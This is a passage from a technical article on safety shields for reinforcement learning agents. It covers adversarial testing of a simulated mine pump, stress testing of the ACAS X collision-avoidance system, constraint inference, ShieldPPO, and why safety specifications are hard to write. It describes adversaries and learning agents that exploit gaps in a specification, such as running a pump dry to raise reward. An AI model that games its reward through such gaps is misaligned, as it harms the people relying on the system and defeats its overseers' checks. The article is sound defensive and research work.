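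4. Revise the specification, the labels or the equipment, recompute the shield and train the adversary again.

The shield blocks every route to harm that the formulas cover, so the adversary's successes come from omissions, wrong labels, false assumptions or faults in the simulator. Human reviewers have to sort these successes by cause. For example, if water flows uphill in a run, reviewers should fix the simulator rather than add a rule.

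Take the simulated mine again, with its high-water mark at 10 and a pump that removes 6 units a step. Suppose 1 unit flows in each step, the water starts at 9 and there is no methane. The adversary earns a point whenever the pump runs with fewer than 6 units available:

| Step | Water at the start | Available with inflow | Pump | Adversary's points so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | on | 0 |
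| 2 | 4 | 5 | on | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | on | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | on | 3 |

Neither signal is ever present, so nothing triggers the shield. The adversary should find this failure quickly, since it only has to leave the pump on. A mechanic watching the replay sees the pump running in an empty sump, and the engineer adds `lowwater` to the specification, with its guarantee and assumption.

The second round shows that one revision may not be enough. If `lowwater` means fewer than 6 units, the adversary can still pump at 9 units, which leaves 4, and pump once more before the new rule takes effect. The engineer could redefine `lowwater` to mean that the sump might hold fewer than 6 units at the *next* step, which would make it true below 12 units while the pump runs and below 6 while it is off.

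In a third round, the adversary would run into the known conflict between the high-water and low-water rules, which occurs when the water is at 11 and the pump is running. Raising the high-water mark to 12 removes the conflict. In this simulator, the pump then always has its 6 units.

The test should also include an ordinary agent trained on the real reward. The adversary shows what harm the shield permits, but an ordinary agent is needed to see which of that harm increases the real reward. In the invented 24-step day, the ordinary agent already ran the pump dry because power was cheap. An engineer with little time might repair that kind of failure first, but a change in the electricity tariff could make the agent's reward higher for a different kind.

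*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent somewhat like this adversary. The researchers trained a snake in a video game with rewards that encouraged it to cut off an enemy snake. When they removed the shield, agents trained with it performed worse than the agent trained without one and were worse at avoiding safety violations. This was true even of agents that had lost 100 points for every blocked action.

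If a mine's methane sensor fails, the shield receives a false label and allows pumping. An agent that has always relied on the shield may have learned little about avoiding danger itself. Engineers should therefore also test the finished agent with each sensor stuck at a harmless reading.

### Evidence from related kinds of testing

Searching for failures in this way resembles falsification, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes as looking for an input that makes a system violate its specification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. To test the specification itself, the engineer searches instead for inputs that lead to harm, as judged by a measure independent of the specification.

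*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. It defined harm as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This definition doesn't mention the system's alerts or internal logic, so a near collision counts as harm even when pilots follow the system's advice correctly.

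In adaptive stress testing, the adversary controls the environment but not the system under test. In the aircraft tests, it influenced how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It received a large reward for a near collision, and otherwise a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft. The reward also favoured likely events, because the adversary would otherwise tend to find absurd ones. The researchers had no access to the prototype's internal state, so the adversary chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives the simulator's complexity as another reason for this design.

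The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond to the first instruction. One aircraft then began to climb from below the other, and the correction came too late.

The researchers started from positions likely to lead to trouble and searched for the worst outcome, so their result does not mean that ACAS X fails in 18 per cent of encounters. Some of the failures also depended on a pilot briefly flying against the instruction, which Lee and colleagues note pilots don't normally do. In the other 82 encounters, the search may have missed a near collision or there may have been none to find. In other simulations, ACAS X had between 17 and 54 per cent fewer near collisions than its predecessor.

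A tester of the mine pump should combine the two kinds of adversary. The combined adversary should lose points for choosing unlikely weather or gas bursts, but not for choosing any of the agent's permitted actions, because a learning agent may come to take any of them.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method for testing an agent by starting it close to danger. A search program plays Super Mario Bros. by trying actions and going back whenever Mario dies. Boundary states are the points on its successful route where a wrong move led to unavoidable death. The tester replays the route to one of these states, hands control to the trained agent and records whether it dies within 40 steps.

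The researchers tested three agents without shields, each trained for 80,000 episodes, and ran every test ten times. The least safe agent failed about 38 per cent of the basic tests and the safest failed 10 per cent. Starting the agents slightly before or after the boundary states exposed further failures. Agents with higher rewards tended to fail less often (a correlation of −0.7), but the least safe agent kept dying despite a large penalty for each death.

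The search has to repeat each action often enough to see the environment's rarer responses. To see a response of probability *p* with confidence *c*, it needs

*n* = log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*)

repetitions, rounded up. With 90 per cent confidence, that means 22 repetitions for a response that occurs one time in ten. In the simulated mine, methane appears after a clear step with probability 1/6, so 13 are enough. An event that occurs once in a thousand steps needs 2,302.

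For a shielded agent, the tester should use the independent harm measure to identify the boundary states, because tests that start on the edge of breaking the formula would mostly show that the shield works. For the pump, a useful test would start with 9 units in the sump and the pump already running. The method also depends on the route the search happens to find. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that a single route may pass near only some of the dangers in a complex environment.

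### Inferring rules from demonstrations

Skilled operators may follow rules that nobody has written down. Constraint inference is meant to recover these rules from records of what the operators did. It assumes that they wanted a high reward and obeyed some hidden constraints. If they repeatedly passed up an action that would have increased the reward, the program treats that action as forbidden.

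Suppose a mine has 30 days of records from its human operators, and the program's reward is the money saved on electricity. The program predicts that an operator without constraints would pump from a nearly empty sump on 40 per cent of days, but the records contain no case of this. If the days are independent, the chance of that is 0.6³⁰, or about two in ten million, so the program infers a ban on pumping at low water. It can do so even if no engineer has thought of the hazard, provided that the records include the water level.

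The same records may show that nobody ever pumped at night, when power was cheapest. If the program predicted night pumping on 60 per cent of days, the chance of seeing none in 30 days is 0.4³⁰, or about one in a trillion. The evidence for a ban on night pumping is even stronger than the evidence for the low-water rule. But the operators may just have worked day shifts, and the program can't distinguish a habit from a constraint if both cost the operators money.

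Constraint inference also misses dangers that people had no incentive to risk. If the operators had paid a flat rate for power, they would have gained nothing by pumping early, and the program could not have learned anything about low water from their restraint. The program could also wrongly infer that running the pump dry is allowed if a careless operator did so twice without visible damage.

The engineer should therefore ask the operators about each inferred constraint. A question such as "Why do you never pump at night?" would probably settle the matter in a minute. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a related idea to rewards. A robot arm names the feature it is uncertain about and then asks for a demonstration. The paper's user study compares this with two alternatives, asking for a demonstration without explanation and first showing people what the robot does. For the mine,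 the program could name the water level and ask an operator to demonstrate pumping with the sump nearly empty, preferably in the simulator.

### Extending the shield after an accident

A shield can also learn from past harm. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) introduces ShieldPPO, an agent that starts without any safety specification. Whenever it makes a catastrophic mistake, it stores the state and the action in a table, and its shield blocks that action in that state from then on.

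ShieldPPO was tested in a grid world where rare patches of lava appeared between the start and the goal. It never repeated a mistake, as its design ensures, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. ShieldPPO was also the only one to settle reliably on the best route. One cautious algorithm made even fewer mistakes, but only because it had learned to hardly move. Ten agents sharing a table learned the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group.

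Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge three strong assumptions: that the environment has a limited set of distinct states, that the table fits in memory, and that the agent learns at once which action was catastrophic. The last is hard to meet outside a game. If an accident became unavoidable ten steps before it happened, blocking the final action would not prevent it. They suggest running a simulator backwards to find the decisive action, or having experts investigate as they do after air accidents.

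In the pump example, a table's usefulness also depends on how the shield records states. Suppose the pump burns out in an empty sump. If the shield records only `highwater` and `methane`, the new entry forbids pumping whenever both are false, including when the sump is half full. If it records the exact water level, the entry applies only at that level, and another pump may burn out at the next level before the shield forbids pumping there too. A shield that uses a statistical model to generalize from its entries can cover similar states, but it may then block safe actions or allow a known mistake again. The best response to the accident is to add a new proposition, `lowwater`, which a person has to define.

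The harm must also occur once before the shield can prevent it. That may be acceptable for a ruined pump in a mine, but not for an explosion. An adversary in a simulator can cause some of these first accidents without real damage, as long as the simulator includes the danger.

### Near misses and the checks after each revision

A mine can gather evidence even on days without an accident, which are most days. The shield should log each intervention with the rule that triggered it and the raw readings. The operators should also log how close each harm measure came to its limit, whether or not the shield acted. One such measure is Lee and colleagues' smallest distance between two aircraft. For the pump, it could be the least water available while the motor was running.

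| | Harm measure near its limit | Harm measure far from its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shield intervened | The rule probably helped; check whether it acted early enough | Possibly a needless ban |
| Shield did not intervene | Possible omission or wrong label | Normal operation |

The lower-left cell deserves the most attention, and an intervention log alone would leave it empty. It would include a day on which the pump ran with 7 units available, one more than it needs. This near miss involves no violation or damage, but it could lead someone to propose the low-water rule before a pump burns out.

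After every revision, the engineer has to repeat the earlier checks, because a new rule can change what the old ones achieve. If the new rule conflicts with an old one, the engineer finds out immediately, because no shield exists. Other effects are harder to notice. Raising the high-water mark from 10 to 12 protects the pump from running dry but makes a flood more likely. At the fastest inflow, the water now rises from the mark to the simulator's maximum in three steps instead of four, while methane still keeps the pump off for four steps on average.

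A differential version of adaptive stress testing can look for such side effects. Lee and colleagues run two simulators side by side, one with the new system and one with the old. They reward the search when the new system leads to harm and penalize it when the old one does, so that it looks for failures that the revision introduced. For the mine, the search should find a period of heavy inflow and persistent gas in which the old mark keeps the water just below the danger level and the new one doesn't. The engineer can keep that run as a permanent test, together with every harmful run the reviewers and adversaries have found. The safety manager then has to decide whether the extra protection for the pump is worth the smaller margin against a flood.

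## Why writing the property is often harder than computing the shield

Each revision of the mine pump's low-water rule needed people's judgment, while a program recomputed the shield without anybody's help.

Many people who work with formal methods would find it typical that the property is harder to write than the shield is to compute. By "harder" they may mean that writing the property takes more of people's time, that no procedure is sure to get it right, or that its errors are harder to notice. It can be harder in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a property that fits on one line may need a shield that no computer can produce.

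### The argument and its premises

The argument begins with the computation, which has a precise input and an output that a program can check. The input is a game with some states marked unsafe, and the output is the winning region W. To check W, a short program visits each state in it and confirms that the state is not unsafe and that some action leads only to states in W, however the environment responds. If every state passes, an agent that starts in W can stay safe forever, even if the program that computed W was full of bugs. (A region smaller than necessary also passes, but it only causes needless bans.)

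Unlike computing the shield, writing the specification has no formal input, because the intent is not a formal object. Automated checks can compare a formula only with other things that people wrote. Suppose an engineer proves that the pump's methane rule follows from `G ¬explosion`. The engineer still has to make sure that `explosion` means what the miners mean by it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that software proofs can link one specification to another, but the topmost one remains open to doubt.

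This shows only that no program can certify the match. People may still get a simple property right nearly every time, so the argument also needs a premise about what happens when they get it wrong.

Errors in computing a shield are usually obvious, but errors in the specification can go unnoticed. If the synthesis program runs out of memory, the engineer gets no shield, whereas if the formula is missing a G ("always") operator, the program still produces one.

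Engineers notice some specification errors at once because the errors make the specification unrealizable. Tools, however, can fail silently. Fonseca and colleagues found a build program that stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so it reported success whenever the underlying prover crashed, even for code that asserted `false`. Engineers can catch this kind of fault by feeding the tool an obviously wrong program. They have no equally simple test for a missing hazard, because they would first have to think of the hazard.

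### What the computation costs in theory

The worst-case computing time depends heavily on the kind of specification:

| Specification | Worst-case time to compute a controller or shield |
|---|---|
| Safety property, already combined with the model into a game | linear in the size of the game graph |
| GR(1) | polynomial in the number of states |
| Full LTL | doubly exponential in the length of the formula |

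Könighofer and colleagues give the result for safety games, and *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* cites the polynomial algorithm for GR(1) as the reason for using that fragment. For full LTL, Rozier notes that deciding whether a specification is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth in the worst case. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) is about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and about 18 billion billion when *n* is 6.

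Engineers can usually use the kinds of specification in the table that need less computing time. The mine pump's two guarantees are plain safety rules, and GR(1) can express most of the common requirement patterns. But the table measures computing time against the size of a game or formula that somebody has already written, so it leaves out the work of writing it.

### What it costs in practice

Rozier called specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems. She gives figures for this work from model checking, in which a program tests whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. For one air traffic control protocol, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and checking them then took the computer less than 10 hours. In a follow-up study that compared many possible designs of a more complex version, people spent over 1,000 hours preparing 1,620 combinations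 of models and specifications. The computer checked each combination in about five minutes, or roughly 135 hours in total.

The ratio is limited evidence because the human hours include building the models as well as writing the formulas, and an hour of an engineer's time is not comparable to an hour of computing. Computing a shield also requires a model, so the preparation would be similar, but the figures don't separate out the time spent on the safety property.

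Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 computer science students for a semester as they wrote specifications in the language Spectra and ran the resulting controllers in simulation. The students worked in pairs on two robot tasks, controlling a vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction. They saved 599 versions of 88 specifications and exchanged thousands of messages with the researchers.

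All the participants reported finding bugs in specifications that they had at first considered correct and that had passed the checks for realizability and well-separation. One team had written assumptions where it needed guarantees, and neither check detected the mistake. Another team believed for a while that everything worked, because some faults appeared only once in many simulated runs.

The study also gives reason to doubt that synthesis is the easy part. Twelve per cent of the specifications the students saved were unrealizable, and about a tenth of all discussions concerned this problem. One team got a counterstrategy with more than 200 states, which it found practically impossible to follow. Another got an unrealizable core of 14 guarantees and had to wait at least half an hour for each check.

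Much of that effort was work on the specification, since the students were trying to find out which of their rules conflicted. The computation did cause the waiting, which also made the specification harder to write because the students could no longer try a small change and look at the result. Ma'ayan and Maoz had deliberately not taught them how the synthesizer works, so experienced engineers would probably have had less trouble with both.

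### Bugs in verified software

Software with a machine-checked proof offers another test, because researchers can look for the bugs that remain. Fonseca and colleagues searched three distributed systems, in which several computers act together as one service. The systems were IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all research prototypes. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeated a condition that was already true, so it could never fail |
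| Verification tools | 3 | The build program counted a crashed prover as a success |
| Shim layer (the unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk) | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The last row is a success for verification. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems.

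The other rows support the bottleneck argument only if "specification" includes assumptions. The shim-layer bugs arose because the verified code relied on behaviour that the surrounding code did not provide, much as a shield relies on assumption 2 or on a correctly placed methane sensor. Only two bugs were in the properties themselves. This count may understate the share of wrong properties, because they may be easier to miss. Neither of the two made a server crash or return a wrong result, whereas nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. The exact proportions mean little because the sample is only 16 bugs in three systems.

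### Systems without a coherent specification

For some systems, more time may not be enough to write a specification. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, argues that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification for most systems. The essay contrasts verifying a compiler with verifying a web browser. A formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be extremely expensive, but researchers have already verified a compiler and know how to do it. They wouldn't know what to prove about a web browser, because nobody has a formal account of what a browser is.

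The essay's hypothesis is that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". Good specifications tend to involve simple mathematics, a clearly bounded system, users and designers who agree on what they want, and little need for change. Verification has succeeded in compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels, which fit this description.

The main counterexample is the PDF format, which has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. PDF readers try to open as many files as possible, so each repairs faulty documents in its own way. When Galois worked on a formal specification, it couldn't classify most of the documents in a large collection as good or bad. After several years, its specification matched neither what existing PDF readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do.

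The essay is based on experience with clients and gives no count of the systems that resist specification. Its claim about verification also needs qualifying. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, agrees that people often don't know what they want a specification to be, but he insists that proofs are hard too. IronFleet took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of verified code, about four lines a day. Shields largely avoid this problem because a program computes the winning region, so nobody has to write a proof. The difference in difficulty between writing a property and enforcing it is therefore greater for shields than for most verified software.

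The mine pump nearly fits the essay's description of a good case, because it has few signals and everybody agrees that floods and explosions are bad. A traffic rule against braking without good reason is more like PDF, because drivers, judges and engineers might never agree on whether a plastic bag on the road is a good reason to brake.

*Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists could not agree on what a specification is when they met in September 2025 at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Some defined it as a description of expected behaviour, while others counted nearly anything, including the code itself. They instead discussed the qualities of specifications, such as whether people can read and analyse them. The organizers also wrote that little is known about what makes a specification correct.

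Alcino Cunha's talk at the seminar bears on how much tools can help an engineer. He described a large study of students learning the specification language Alloy. The researchers tested several kinds of hints, including pictures of a counterexample. Only hints that gave the exact location of an error helped the students at the time, and none improved what they retained. A teacher can give that kind of hint because the exercise has a known answer, but the engineer at the mine has nobody to supply the answer.

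Artificial intelligence may widen the gap. Galois expects easily produced machine-written proofs to let people quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, after which a lack of specifications would keep them from verifying more. AI systems can draft specifications too, but preliminary results that Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented at Dagstuhl suggest caution. He gave people and AI agents the same task of designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents' documents, which he called "specifictions", were well formed, but the agents often settled on details too early and let one misunderstanding lead to others.

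### When the shield is the harder part

Avoiding collisions is the clearest exception to the bottleneck argument. The rule `G ¬collision` fits on one line, and for drones on a grid, a collision can simply mean that two of them are in the same cell. The computation is another matter. Suppose the airspace has 1,000 cells, and a program can process a million states a second:

| Drones | Joint positions | Time for one pass |
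|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 3 | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 5 | 1 quadrillion | 32 years |

The algorithm is still linear in the size of the game, but every extra drone multiplies that size by 1,000. Programs that process large groups of similar states together can often do far better. Even so, Könighofer and colleagues say that the state of the art is billions of states and that real applications may need much more.

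A continuous quantity, such as speed or the water level in a real mine, has infinitely many values. Engineers can divide it into intervals, but narrow intervals produce more states, and wide ones force the shield to ban actions that may be safe. Other methods compute with formulas or geometric shapes that cover many values at once. But for general models that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, whether an unsafe state is reachable is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every such model.

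Partial observation causes a different kind of growth, because a shield that can't observe the exact state has to track every state the system might be in. A system with 20 states has more than a million possible sets of states. In a probabilistic model, the shield also needs the probability of each state, and there are infinitely many ways to distribute those probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues describe computing policies for such models as "hard or even undecidable".

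They add that most verification problems are undecidable in distributed settings, where several agents act on different information. If each drone carries its own shield, that shield may not have access to the other drones' sensor readings. A central shield that receives all the readings avoids this problem but has to handle every combination of the drones' positions.

These results concern the general problem, but researchers have built shields for particular cases. One method for partial observation allows only actions that the program can show to be safe, which protects the system but also blocks some safe actions. Researchers have also built both centralized and distributed shields for multi-agent systems.

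Computing the shield is sometimes the harder part. In the drone example, it takes far more effort than stating the rule, and it may be impossible. But the engineers would know that they had no shield, unlike the missing rule about low water, which the mine's engineers were unaware of.

Simplifying the model to make the computation feasible can bring back the difficulty of specifying the problem correctly. For example, engineers might let each drone's shield consider only the nearest other drone. The game then has a million states again, but the shield is correct only if two other drones never close in at once, and the engineers have to justify that assumption. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a similar gap between model and software in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. One action is a single step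 in the protocol, but the software carries it out as several concurrent operations for speed. A model of the protocol alone cannot reveal bugs that depend on the order of those operations.

### Is a partial specification enough?

Supporters of shielding can reply that a shield doesn't need a complete specification, because it enforces a few bans and leaves the rest to the agent. For example, a shield that prevents explosions is useful even if it doesn't keep the pump from running dry.

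The Galois essay itself gives the example of the compiler for the programming language Rust, which rejects programs that could cause certain memory errors but accepts programs that may do many other things wrong. Wayne similarly argues for verifying only some properties, because developers may not know everything their customers want but can safely assume that customers don't want crashes or security holes.

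This reply answers much of the Galois argument as it applies to shields. The engineers can ban running the pump when methane is present without first giving a coherent account of everything a mine should do. The reply is less convincing when a hazard missing from the specification increases the agent's reward, as running the pump dry did.

Critics can also answer that people may mistake a partial guarantee for a complete one. The nearest evidence comes from *IronFleet*, which presents a method for building "practical and provably correct distributed systems" and says that its main programs obey a concise safety specification. That specification did not require exactly-once behaviour, in which servers carry out a request once even if the network delivers it twice. Without this behaviour, a duplicated request to add one to a counter could raise it by two.

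IronFleet's software did discard duplicates. To test the specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code so that the software no longer discarded them, and the verifier accepted the altered program. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include exactly-once behaviour. They added a comment to the code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues wrote that the gap had not been obvious to them at first, though they were studying the system in detail.

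This is a single case with expert readers, and it involved no shield, so it can't show how often people misread such claims. But a mine manager who hears that the pump is "provably safe" is less likely to spot a missing rule than researchers reading the code. The partial specification is useful as long as the manager knows what it leaves out.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier for advanced AI systems. A shield depends on the same three ingredients, on a much smaller scale. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and the specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

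The mine's specification can list a few hazards, but one for a general-purpose AI system might have to cover every kind of harm. People disagree about whether withholding a benefit counts as harm, and about how to compare an injury to one person with a small risk to thousands. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to write such specifications and treat the difficulties as research problems.

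Critics have also questioned whether an accurate enough world model is possible. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive strong guarantees, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to specify which of the predicted effects count as harm.

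Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that checks AI systems in particular applications, such as balancing an electricity grid. In a single application, engineers can name the harms one by one. A rule against overloading a power line is much closer to `G ¬flood` than to a general definition of harm.
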